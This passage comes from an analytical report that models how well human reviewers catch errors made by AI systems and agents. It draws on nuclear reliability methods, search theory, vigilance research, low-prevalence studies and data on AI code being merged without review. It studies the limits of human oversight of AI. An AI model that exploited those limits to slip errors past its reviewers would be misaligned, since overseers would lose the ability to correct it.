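Between 1 and 10 minutes, the Korean curve shows a higher probability of failure than THERP's median but stays below THERP's upper bound. After 10 minutes, the two curves nearly coincide. This mildly supports THERP, but the data can't test the part of its curve that matters most in a nuclear risk model. With 125 times, the lowest probability the formula can produce is 1/126, or about 0.008. THERP's values of 0.001 at 30 minutes and 0.0001 at an hour are far below that. The 125 times also come from only 12 crews, so they are not 125 independent tests.

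The pooled curve hides a large difference between emergencies and abnormal events. Crews took 9.1 minutes on average to diagnose emergencies and 4.6 minutes to diagnose abnormal events, with a standard deviation of just under 3 minutes in both. If the times were lognormal, crews would still not have diagnosed about 32% of emergencies after 10 minutes, compared with about 5% of abnormal events. A single curve for all of an AI system's outputs would similarly hide the difference between easy and hard ones.

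### What the curves predict at 86 seconds

THERP gives no failure probability for 86 seconds, but an analyst can interpolate between its values of 1 at one minute and 0.1 at ten minutes. The result is about 0.9 with a logarithmic scale for probability only, and about 0.7 with logarithmic scales for both probability and time. In the running case, reviewers would therefore miss between 14 and 18 of the 20 daily errors because they ran out of time.

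This is unrealistic for an easy item. A reviewer who sees a payment of £50,000 on a claim for £500 needs only a few seconds. Nuclear operators can also respond quickly when the signal is clear. In the ORE data that Boring and colleagues reproduce, crews at pressurised-water reactors took an average of 16 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand after the automatic shutdown had failed. Taking 16 seconds as the median and 0.57 as σ, HCR/ORE gives a probability of about 0.002 that a crew would need more than 86 seconds.

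The times in THERP are for diagnosing a reactor accident. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, timed crews following an 11-step procedure to check the plant's condition and then a flowchart to identify the event. The averages ranged from 320 seconds for a total loss of feedwater to 625 seconds for an excessive demand for steam. Nobody could finish that in 86 seconds, but checking a benefit decision is different work. Analysts studying benefit decisions can still compare the time needed with the time available, but they shouldn't use THERP's minutes to do it.

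The SPAR-H worksheet in Kelly and Boring (2009), *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the NRC, divides the error probability by 10 for extra time, but only if the person has more than 30 minutes. It would not lower the error probability for a reviewer who gets four minutes for a two-minute check.

In a review queue, 86 seconds is only an average. Reviewers who set their own pace can use the time they save on easy cases for hard ones, but the supervisor of an agent has to meet each deadline separately.

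### The alarm that starts the clock

In a control room, the time for diagnosis starts when operators notice an alarm or an abnormal reading. They then know that something is wrong and have to find out what. But a wrong AI output may look exactly like a correct one, in which case the reviewer has no cue to start diagnosing.

The server agent's alert doesn't solve this problem, because it appears before every deletion, whether the deletion is right or wrong. If the agent is wrong 2% of the time, 49 of every 50 alerts precede a correct action. A supervisor who glances at the alert and sees nothing odd may never start the check that was timed in the trials. If the supervisor never starts it, the probability of failure stays the same however long the agent waits, instead of falling along the curve.

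### Actions faster than any diagnosis

Reactor crews often have minutes or hours to think before an accident becomes irreversible, whereas software can send a payment or delete a file in a fraction of a second.

Boring and colleagues list standard time estimates for simple computer actions: 1.35 seconds to prepare mentally, 1.10 to point the mouse and 0.20 to press a button. Pressing an on-screen stop button therefore takes 2.65 seconds, not counting the time needed to work out whether the agent's action is wrong. If the action takes effect within a second of appearing on the screen, the supervisor can't stop it in time, so the catch rate for that action is zero.

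The time available is therefore partly a design choice. An organisation can make the agent wait before irreversible actions, or make those actions reversible for a period, as a bank does when it holds a payment. Without such a delay, live supervision can stop the agent's next action but not the current one, so a risk model should count it as preventing only later harm.

### Time without evidence

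*Some Insights for Assessing Diagnosis Error Probabilities of Operators in Advanced MCRs* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2018) provides good evidence against HCR/ORE's assumption that people will reach a correct diagnosis if they have long enough. The paper examines 18 diagnosis tasks from simulator studies, seven with Korean crews and eleven from the Halden laboratory in Norway. Several pairs of tasks allowed the same amount of time but had opposite results.

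| Time available | Crews that failed one task | Crews that failed another |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| 32 minutes | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 minutes | 9 of 9 | 0 of 7 |

In the 100-minute task that every crew failed, the operators had no procedure, indicators or training for the situation. In the 4-minute task that every crew failed, an indicator had malfunctioned. The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain such wide gaps.

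Kim and colleagues also used their data to update THERP's curve. The updated curve gives a failure probability of about 0.00007 at 100 minutes under good working conditions. An analyst would have to multiply this by almost 15,000 for bad conditions to reach the certain failure that Kim and colleagues observed. The largest multiplier they estimated was about 9.

For a reviewer, the missing indicator could be a document that the AI system used but didn't display, or a fact about the applicant that nobody recorded. The reviewer could study the screen for hours and still approve the wrong decision. In such cases, the probability of a miss levels off well above zero as the available time increases.

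### A two-part model

It is better to estimate lateness and misjudgement separately. Let *L* be the probability that the person runs out of time, and *W* the probability of a wrong judgement when there is enough time:

miss probability = L + (1 − L) × W

The first term covers reviewers who are too late, and the second covers those who finish in time but wrongly approve. With unlimited time, *L* falls to zero, but the miss probability falls only to *W*. An error that gives the reviewer no cue counts toward *W*, because more time won't reveal it.

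Nuclear analysts have distinguished failures to respond from misdiagnoses for decades. Pickard, Lowe and Garrick estimated the two separately and used a "confusion matrix" to identify which plant conditions operators might mistake for one another. A similar matrix for the running case would list the kinds of wrong decision that look most like correct ones.

Jung's simulator records suggest that misdiagnosis is the larger part. In 105 records, crews misdiagnosed the event 11 times and were late 4 times. That gives an *L* of 4/105, or 0.04, and a *W* of 11/101, or 0.11. A curve that counted only lateness would have left out 11 of the 15 problems. All 15 occurred in the three event types that included complicated scenarios, and none in the 21 records of the two simpler types. These were training sessions in which instructors stepped in when a crew took too long, so the counts are a rough guide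 to the balance between the two parts rather than true failure rates.

The model can help an organisation decide whether to provide more time or better evidence. The table uses the server supervisor example again, with a median of 43 seconds and a σ of 0.57, and compares two illustrative values of *W*.

| Agent's wait | L | Miss probability if W = 0.3 | Miss probability if W = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
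| 43 seconds | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 86 seconds | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 172 seconds | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 344 seconds | less than 0.001 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

At 43 seconds, doubling the wait lowers the miss probability more than improving the evidence by cutting *W* from 0.3 to 0.1. At 86 seconds, better evidence helps more, lowering the miss probability from 0.38 to 0.20, while doubling the wait lowers it to 0.31. Beyond 172 seconds, more time barely lowers the miss probability.

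The effect of *L* depends on what the agent does when the wait ends without an answer. The formula assumes that it goes ahead, so every late judgement on a wrong action is a miss. If the agent cancels the action instead, lateness causes false alarms rather than misses. Suppose the agent proposes 1,000 deletions a day, 20 of them wrong, and supervisors take equally long over right and wrong ones. With an 86-second wait, going ahead by default lets through about 2 wrong deletions a day because of lateness. Cancelling by default stops those 2 but also blocks about 110 correct ones. This may be justified for deletions that nobody can undo, but not for routine work.

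The two parts also affect each other. Two of the crews that Kim and colleagues studied reached the right diagnosis too late, one because it worked slowly and the other because its members got into an unrelated discussion. A supervisor who can see that time is running out may instead approve on a hunch. That lowers *L* and raises *W*, so an organisation that records only missed deadlines would see an improvement even if the supervisor caught fewer errors.

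## How do quotas and time per item affect what reviewers catch?

For reviewers with a queue, staffing and the volume of work decide how long each item gets:

time per item = reviewers × hours each × 3,600 / items per day

In the running case, a reviewer has 86 seconds for each decision. If the AI system starts deciding 2,000 applications a day and nobody hires more reviewers, that falls to 43 seconds. Raising a reviewer's quota from 250 to 500 decisions in a six-hour day has the same effect.

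### The inspection-search curve

A simple curve turns time per item into a catch rate:

catch rate = p_max × (1 − exp(−t/τ))

Here *t* is the time spent on the item, τ is the average time the reviewer takes to find an error they are able to find, and p_max is the catch rate with unlimited time. The exponential part comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden targets. If people look steadily and have no idea where the target is, their chance of finding it in the next second stays the same, so the chance that they still haven't found it decays exponentially. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) applies this law to people who check AI drafts.

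The curve is a special case of the two-part model in the previous section, with *L* (lateness) equal to exp(−t/τ) and *W* (misjudgement) equal to 1 − p_max.

Suppose, for illustration, that τ is 60 seconds and p_max is 0.8. A reviewer who spends one minute checking a wrong decision then has a 51% chance of finding the error. A second minute adds 19 percentage points and a third adds 7, so checking has diminishing returns. The table applies the same values to four reviewers who handle different volumes, with the AI still wrong 2% of the time.

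| Decisions per day | Seconds each | Catch rate | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 173 | 0.76 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 86 | 0.61 | 12.2 | 7.8 |
| 2,000 | 43 | 0.41 | 16.4 | 23.6 |
| 4,000 | 22 | 0.24 | 19.4 | 60.6 |

When the volume doubles from 1,000 to 2,000 decisions, the team catches about a third more errors, but the number it misses triples. A manager who counted only catches would conclude that the review had improved. The team can catch at most about 23 errors a day, however many decisions arrive. It has 1,440 minutes, and reviewers find at most 0.016 errors per minute (0.02 × 0.8), the rate at the start of a check.

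Hiring more reviewers also has diminishing returns. With eight reviewers for 1,000 decisions, the team would catch 15.1 errors a day instead of 12.2, a gain of about three errors for 24 extra reviewer-hours.

### Checking fewer items properly

If all decisions are equally risky and reviewers start looking for errors as soon as they open a file, the team catches the most errors by spreading its time evenly, because the first seconds on each item are the most productive. But reviewers often have to read the application before they can start looking. If reading takes 30 seconds, only the time after that counts as *t*.

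At 2,000 decisions a day, a reviewer who checks everything then has 13 seconds of real searching per decision, and the team catches 6.3 of the 40 errors. If it instead checks a random 1,000 at 86 seconds each and releases the rest unread, it catches 9.8. With a start-up time *s*, the search time that yields the most catches per hour is τ × *x*, where *x* solves:

exp(x) = 1 + x + s/τ

For *s* of 30 seconds and τ of 60 seconds, *x* is 0.86, and the best check takes about 81 seconds, including the 30 seconds of reading. A team with less than 81 seconds per item should check only some of the items, and a team with more should check all of them. Checking the riskiest decisions would work better than checking a random half, if the organisation can reliably identify them.

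### How much checking is worth its cost

The queue gives each item 86 seconds because of staffing, not because 86 seconds is the right amount. Lijo works out how long a check should last by comparing the cost of another minute with the expected saving from it. If the AI's error rate is *q* and a missed error costs *D* minutes more than a caught one, checking pays until:

t = τ × ln(q × p_max × D / τ)

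Lijo's version has no p_max, on the assumption that a long enough search finds every error. If each missed error in the running case creates ten extra hours of work, the formula gives 136 seconds per decision. At that pace, 1,000 decisions take almost 38 reviewer-hours, which is more than six reviewers' work.

The formula implies that, at the best checking time, the share of decisions released with an error that the reviewer could have found is τ/D, whatever the AI's error rate. In the example this is 1 in 600, or 1.7 decisions a day. If the AI's error rate fell from 2% to 1%, a well-informed reviewer would cut the check to 94 seconds, and the same 1.7 findable errors a day would get through. Errors that no amount of time would reveal would fall from 4 a day to 2. A better AI system therefore saves reviewers time, but it doesn't reduce the findable errors until its error rate is so low that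 checking is no longer worth the time, which in the example is about 0.2%. To establish such a low rate with 95% confidence, the organisation would need to audit about 1,440 decisions and find no serious errors.

In the same calculation, a reviewer who overrates the AI, believing its error rate is 1% when it is really 2%, spends 94 seconds per item instead of 136, and 3.3 findable errors a day get through instead of 1.7. The team saves 11.6 hours of checking but causes 16.7 hours of extra work later. Another department may do that work, in which case the team's own records show only the saving.

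Underrating the AI does less harm than overrating it. Lijo's formulas give a loss of 6.7τ per item when a reviewer overrates the AI tenfold and 1.4τ when the reviewer underrates it tenfold. These figures depend on the exponential detection curve, but with any detection curve, a reviewer who expects fewer errors never gains by checking longer.

Lijo's experiment tested one AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, rather than human reviewers. The model checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and it could look up the true figures one at a time. It caught none of the errors Lijo had planted with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The early lookups caught a disproportionate share of the errors because the model tended to check suspicious figures first. An exponential curve fitted the results only slightly better than a straight line.

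In another part of the experiment, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, no errors got through. When Lijo told the reviewer the rate was 3%, it made about 7 fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of all briefs went out with a wrong figure. Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it, so all the misses came from skipped lookups. Lijo had written the costs of checking and of errors into the prompt, so this mainly tests whether the model acts on such instructions.

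Lijo cites an experiment with management consultants and GPT-4, a model long since superseded. The task was chosen because GPT-4 did it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% of them were correct. Those with GPT-4 and a short training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% were correct. These results are consistent with the consultants overrating the AI, but Lijo notes that they would also have checked little if they had little at stake.

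### The limit on cervical slides

Better evidence on human quotas comes from laboratories where cytotechnologists screen cervical smears for abnormal cells. In the 1980s, some US laboratories paid them by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) traces the federal limit on daily slides to a 1987 *Wall Street Journal* exposé of these "Pap mills". The limit is 100 slides in an eight-hour day, and proportionally fewer in a shorter one, which leaves an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide.

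Under the regulation, as Roberson (2012) reproduces it, this is an absolute maximum that laboratories must not use as a performance target. Each laboratory must also set an individual limit for every screener and reassess it every six months. Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist, told Paxton that the regulators had chosen the maximum without any scientific backing. Enforcement is also difficult. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories, had never seen one notice its own breach of the limit.

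Automated imaging complicated the limits on daily workload. In 2003 the US Food and Drug Administration approved an imaging system that shows the screener 22 parts of each slide, with a limit of 200 slides a day. By 2011 a professional task force was recommending a maximum of 70, according to *Introduction to Semi-Automated Cytology Workload* (Gagnon, 2012). Regulators had by then started to count a slide as half a slide if the screener viewed only the selected parts. New York State's public health laboratory, the Wadsworth Center (2026), has proposed allowing 80 slides in no less than eight hours, or six minutes each.

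In *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010) tested how speed affected three screeners who used this imaging system. Over eight weeks the screeners worked at their usual pace, then as fast as they felt was safe, then towards a target about 15% higher. Colleagues rescreened every slide.

| | Usual pace | Target pace |
|---|---|---|
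| Slides per day | 88 | 118 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative fraction | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The false-negative fraction nearly doubled, but with only 11 and 21 known misses, chance could explain this (P = 0.08). There is stronger evidence that the share of slides reported as abnormal fell, although the individual screeners' counts give 8.6% at the target pace instead of 8.3%. Multiplying slides per day by the abnormal rate gives about 9 abnormal reports a day at the usual pace and 10 at the target pace. The screeners read 35% more slides but found only roughly 10% more abnormalities, as expected from the search curve.

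In interviews afterwards, the screeners said they had raised their threshold for calling cells abnormal and ignored subtle signs that would normally have led to a full review. In signal detection theory, this is a shift in response criterion. Test results support their account. Among slides with borderline abnormal cells, the share that tested positive for human papillomavirus rose from 48% to 59%, as one would expect if the screeners were reporting only the clearer cases. They had also treated the target as a quota, although Elsheikh and colleagues had told them it wasn't one, and two of them used timers to keep pace.

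The study included only three screeners in one laboratory, and its phases always came in the same order. In a later article, Elsheikh reports that a second study, by Levi and colleagues, had similar findings with three screeners and a different device. The effect may disappear at low workloads. Elsheikh (2012) describes a comparison in which workload made no difference to accuracy below 60 slides a day.

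### Reading volume in radiology

*Computed tomographic colonography* (Obaro, Plumb and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of seven radiologists at two hospitals who had read 5,191 scans of the colon. Later examination or surgery confirmed polyps or cancer in 12.3% of the patients whose scan a radiologist read first that day, and in 7.6% of those whose scan came fifth or later. Radiologists who spent longer on normal scans also found more polyps. About 90% of their positive reports still proved correct, so they weren't simply raising more false alarms.

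Time per scan explains only part of the decline in detection. At one hospital it fell from 19.9 minutes for the first scan to 16.4 for the fifth and later ones, but at the other it stayed constant and detection still declined, which suggests fatigue. The study was observational, and urgent cases may have come earlier in the day, which could also explain some of the decline.

*The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling a radiologist's reading rate raises errors of omission by 25%. In the running case, doubling the volume raises the miss probability from 0.39 to 0.59, an increase of about 50%. The illustrative curve may therefore be too steep for experts who start with enough time.

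### Claims reviewed in seconds

In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported an extreme case, in which doctors at the US insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. An automated system had flagged the claims because the diagnosis didn't match a list of accepted tests and procedures. Cigna disputed the account. The system was far simpler than current AI, but the same arithmetic applies to review time. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, while two-minute checks would take 10,000. With the values assumed above, the search curve gives a catch rate below 2%. No plausible value of τ would make the catch rate acceptable, because 1.2 seconds isn't long enough to open a patient's file.

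### Code at 45 times the volume

Software teams usually have a second engineer read each change before it goes into the product. In 2006 the software company SmartBear published a study of 2,500 such reviews at Cisco, all of code written by people. When reviewers read faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. The study could not measure what share of defects reviewers caught, because nobody knew how many the code contained. SmartBear also had a commercial interest, since it sold code review software. Still, 400 lines an hour, or 9 seconds a line, is a reasonable benchmark for careful reading.

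*Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic stated in an October 2026 filing that each of its engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. If the engineers had read everything at 9 seconds a line in 2024 and spent the same hours reading now, they would have 0.2 seconds a line, about enough to read one word. In the running case, a 45-fold increase would leave reviewers 1.9 seconds per decision. Their catch rate would be 0.025, so they would catch 23 of the 900 daily errors.

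The true ratio is uncertain because the company doesn't specify what counts as a contribution. In June, Richmond (2026) reported in *Anthropic Technical Expert* 8 times more code per quarter, which would leave 1.1 seconds to review each line. But even with a generous allowance for measurement error, a 45-fold increase is incompatible with full human review. Lijo points out that review time limits how much faster any reviewed work can go. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one, so a person who reviews every output can work at most 3.7 times faster, even if the AI takes no time.

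Engineers can get past this limit only by reading less of the code or leaving the reading to other AI systems. Both happen in public software projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 pull requests (proposed code changes) written by AI agents in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and another 23% were reviewed only by AI agents. People left a visible review on the remaining 16%, though they may have read some of the other changes without commenting.

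Review coverage seems to be improving. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that 34% of projects with agent-written changes merged all of them unreviewed in May 2025, compared with 13% in February 2026. In the median project, almost no changes went unreviewed. Both results can be true if a minority of projects produce most of the unreviewed changes, and the samples also differ.

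Evidence on how much effort reviewers spend per change is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that projects merge agent-written changes faster than human ones, but only by a negligible amount. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. More rounds could mean closer reading or worse code, and the time to merge includes hours when nobody is looking at the change. Neither measure gives the reading time required for the search curve, so a company that wants to estimate *t* for its own reviewers has to time them.

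## What happens to attention when errors are rare and shifts are long?

A reviewer with enough time for every item can still stop noticing errors. Detection rates tend to fall during a long watch, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Both effects matter for AI oversight, where shifts last hours and a good AI system is rarely wrong.

### The clock test

Norman Mackworth began the laboratory study of vigilance in the 1940s at the request of the Royal Air Force. His participants watched a clock-like device whose pointer moved in single steps, and had to report occasional double steps. According to *Relationship of Event-Related Potentials to the Vigilance Decrement*, their accuracy fell by 10–15% after about 30 minutes and then declined more gradually. Psychologists call this drop in accuracy the vigilance decrement. It typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes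 of a task, with half of it in the first 15 minutes, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of this research. The largest synthesis it describes is a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity (d′) fell in the vast majority of conditions, and the average effect size was 0.71, which is fairly large for psychology.

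Few of those experiments resemble reviewing AI decisions. Only four of the conditions combined a slow pace with letters, numbers or words, the closest match to a reviewer who reads one application every 86 seconds. Mackworth's double step vanished at once, whereas a wrong decision stays on the screen until the reviewer acts. The psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection doesn't decline when the signal stays visible. The vigilance decrement is therefore a greater concern for someone watching an agent's actions scroll past than for someone working through a queue.

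Evidence from professionals is mixed. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, gave airport security officers a 60-minute simulated baggage-screening task and found no fall in performance. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, warn that standard laboratory findings may not apply directly to real work. However, the radiologists in the previous section found fewer polyps in scans they read later in the day.

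### Lower sensitivity or a stricter criterion

Suppose the catch rate of the team in the running case falls from 80% to 66%. A 20% loss of sensitivity would be enough to cause this. John Swets found statistically significant losses of about that size in a review of 1970s experiments. With that loss, the team would still reject 98 good decisions a day. The catch rate would also fall to 66% if the reviewers kept their sensitivity but demanded more evidence before objecting. They would then reject only about 43 good decisions a day.

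The remedy depends on which of these has happened. If sensitivity has fallen, the organisation can try shorter watches, rest or a clearer display. If reviewers have instead adopted a stricter criterion, they may be fully alert, so rest won't necessarily help. The organisation then has to change how often reviewers expect errors, or how much they think a miss matters, and accept more false alarms as a result.

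When false alarms are rare, it is hard to tell a stricter criterion from a loss of sensitivity. Suppose an observer has a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which gives a catch rate of 75%. If a stricter criterion cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, the catch rate falls to 46%. But in a test with 100 non-signals, the researcher will probably see no false alarms, and a common correction replaces the zero rate with 0.5%. The measured d′ then drops to 2.5, although the observer's sensitivity hasn't changed.

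Thomson and colleagues made this objection to modern vigilance experiments and tested it by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. Some of the other words named animals without four legs, and these lures caused false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures alone, the apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and the shift in criterion remained. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur but think that dismissing sensitivity loss altogether is unwarranted.

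They also point to lapses, when a person looks away or daydreams. During a lapse, the person catches no errors and raises no false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. When researchers reanalysed one large dataset to allow for lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity.

### Why detection falls

Resource theories treat watching as hard work that drains a limited mental capacity. They predict that a reviewer's attention would decline faster with long, dense files than with simple ones, and that rest would help.

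Theories of under-stimulation predict almost the reverse. They hold that monotony lets the mind drift, so the supervisor most at risk is one who has nothing to do for hours because the agent is reliable. Extra activity would help this supervisor but would further tire one whose capacity was already depleted.

On an opportunity-cost account, people's attention shifts when something else seems more worthwhile. If so, a reviewer would miss more errors with a phone on the desk, and could recover without rest if catching errors became more rewarding. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users for *Looks Fine to Me*, one of whom scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. Either boredom or opportunity cost could explain that behavior.

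Mackworth's results don't fit neatly with any of these explanations. A telephone call could restore performance, which is hard to explain with resource theories because a call provides little rest. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so a manager's reminder may not help much. Klein and Feltmate expect several causes to operate together, in proportions that depend on the task.

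Observers may also report fewer signals over time without being tired or bored, because they start out expecting too many and then learn the true rate. An analysis of 30 published studies strongly supported this explanation. A new reviewer would likewise object less often as they learned that the AI was usually right.

### Rare targets

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed that making targets rare in a visual search causes people to miss a much larger share of them, even without time pressure. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Participants searched for a target among other objects, and each display stayed up until they responded. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the frequency of targets has raised miss rates from 10% to 30–40% in such experiments.

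Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Even with these additions, only about 1% of cases had cancer. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that had been missed during screening.

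The false-alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. Combined with the miss rates, those figures give a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. If only the criterion had changed, the radiologists would have missed about 17% of cancers in the clinic instead of 30%. Some of the remaining gap may come from radiologists ending the search too soon, which Wolfe's account of the effect treats as a separate decision and which corresponds to spending less time on each item on the search curve. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory cases weren't patients awaiting a result, so prevalence wasn't the only difference between the settings.

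Across the research as a whole, rare targets mainly shift observers' criterion. Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that observers' criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations on average when targets were rare, with no reliable change in sensitivity. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The smaller studies found larger shifts, so the average may be too high. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses at low prevalence, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

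People are more likely to miss a target when its particular kind is rare, as well as when targets overall are rare. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system with a 2% error rate may make a dozen kinds of error, and reviewers may hardly ever see the most dangerous one.

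### What happens as the AI improves

If the AI's error rate in the running case falls from 2% to 0.2%, 2 of the day's 1,000 decisions are wrong instead of 20. If reviewers demand more evidence before flagging a decision as errors become rarer, they miss a larger share of the errors, so the number of missed errors falls by less than a factor of ten.

Signal detection theory suggests how much stricter they might become. A reviewer who wants to minimise the total cost of misses and false alarms should move the criterion by:

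shift = ln(old odds of error / new odds of error) / d′

With a d′ of 2.12, this is 1.09 standard deviations. The miss probabilities in the table are illustrative and assume that the team starts with a catch rate of 80% and that its sensitivity stays constant.

| AI error rate | Change in criterion | Miss probability | Errors missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | – | 0.20 | 4.0 | 98 |
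| 0.2% | None | 0.20 | 0.4 | 100 |
| 0.2% | Half the calculated shift | 0.38 | 0.8 | 34 |
| 0.2% | Full calculated shift | 0.60 | 1.2 | 9 |

With the full shift, a tenfold improvement in the AI reduces missed errors only to about a third. A risk model that kept the old catch rate would predict 0.4 missed errors a day instead of 1.2. The better AI is still safer, because even if reviewers caught nothing, only 2 errors a day would get through, half as many as before.

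The stricter criterion may also be sensible. Keeping the old one would catch 0.8 more errors a day but reject 91 more good decisions, which is worthwhile only if a miss does over 110 times as much harm as a false alarm. That probably isn't true of a disputed parking fine, but it might be true of a cancelled disability payment.

Reviewers would also get very little practice at catching errors. With the full shift, each of the four would receive a wrong decision every other day and catch about one a week.

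### Breaks, rotation and feedback

In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour break could reduce or eliminate the decline in detection. Much shorter pauses may be enough. In a later experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline. But Buser and colleagues found that a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes of work made no difference to airport screeners' performance. European Union rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes as a precaution, without clear evidence for that figure.

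The case for rotation relies more on reasoning than on measurement. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output and using misses to trigger a break, rotation or retraining. Rotation could relieve boredom if the next job is different. It would do little to relax a strict criterion for flagging errors if reviewers only moved to another queue where errors were just as rare.

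Feedback can help or harm detection. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity fell by 0.40 standard deviations among participants who received periodic feedback and by 1.09 among the rest. Yet Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item increased the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. HEART and SPAR-H both let the analyst count poor feedback as a weakness, but telling reviewers the outcome of every case could make them miss more errors.

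An organisation can reduce the number of rare cases people miss by changing the mix of cases on which it gives feedback. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people labelled images of blood cells on a crowdsourcing platform. In the unlabelled images, 20% of the cells were cancerous. Some participants received feedback on a separate set with the same share, and others on a set in which half were cancerous. The balanced set reduced misses in the unlabelled images but increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that mixing known targets into the cases people searched also reduced misses, but mainly for targets that resembled the known ones. It lists several remedies that failed in earlier studies, including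 a forced delay before responding and a display of the areas the searcher hadn't yet looked at.

Adding reviewers can increase the number of missed errors if the majority decides, because a vote misses any error that most reviewers miss. In laboratory data that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, students missed 51% of cancerous cells when only 10% of cells were cancerous, and majority votes of seven students missed even more. A better method is to ask each person how likely an error is, average the answers, and use cases with known answers to correct the group's tendency to guess too low. On the crowdsourcing platform, with feedback at 20% prevalence, pooled yes-or-no answers from nine people missed 28% of cancerous cells. Averaged and corrected probabilities missed about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%.

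### A session with a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues also tracked 36 people through six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The tasks came in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a defect that the automatic checks missed, and one that visibly failed the checks.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. This is the opposite of a vigilance decrement, but by the second round they had more practice and had seen their first-round results. They gave little sign of knowing when they had missed something, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks with an unfixed silent defect.

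Participants' scrutiny may have faded quickly after a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 that came after one correct task in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. Errors were also much more common in this experiment than in the running case. Two-thirds of the programs had a defect, while the running case has an average of 49 correct decisions between errors.

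## How much does seeing the AI's answer make reviewers miss its errors?

An alert reviewer with plenty of time may still approve a wrong decision because the AI's answer is already on the screen. In the studies that allow a direct comparison, AI help roughly doubled the odds that people missed an error the AI had made. If the team in the running case would miss 4 errors a day without seeing the AI's decisions, it would miss about 7 after seeing them.

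Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself. It can cause errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong output, as when a reviewer approves a wrongful refusal because the AI recommended it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. For example, a reviewer who relies on the AI to point out missing documents may not notice that a payslip is missing. Swain and Guttmann use the terms more broadly, with "omission" covering any step a person skips and "commission" any step a person gets wrong.

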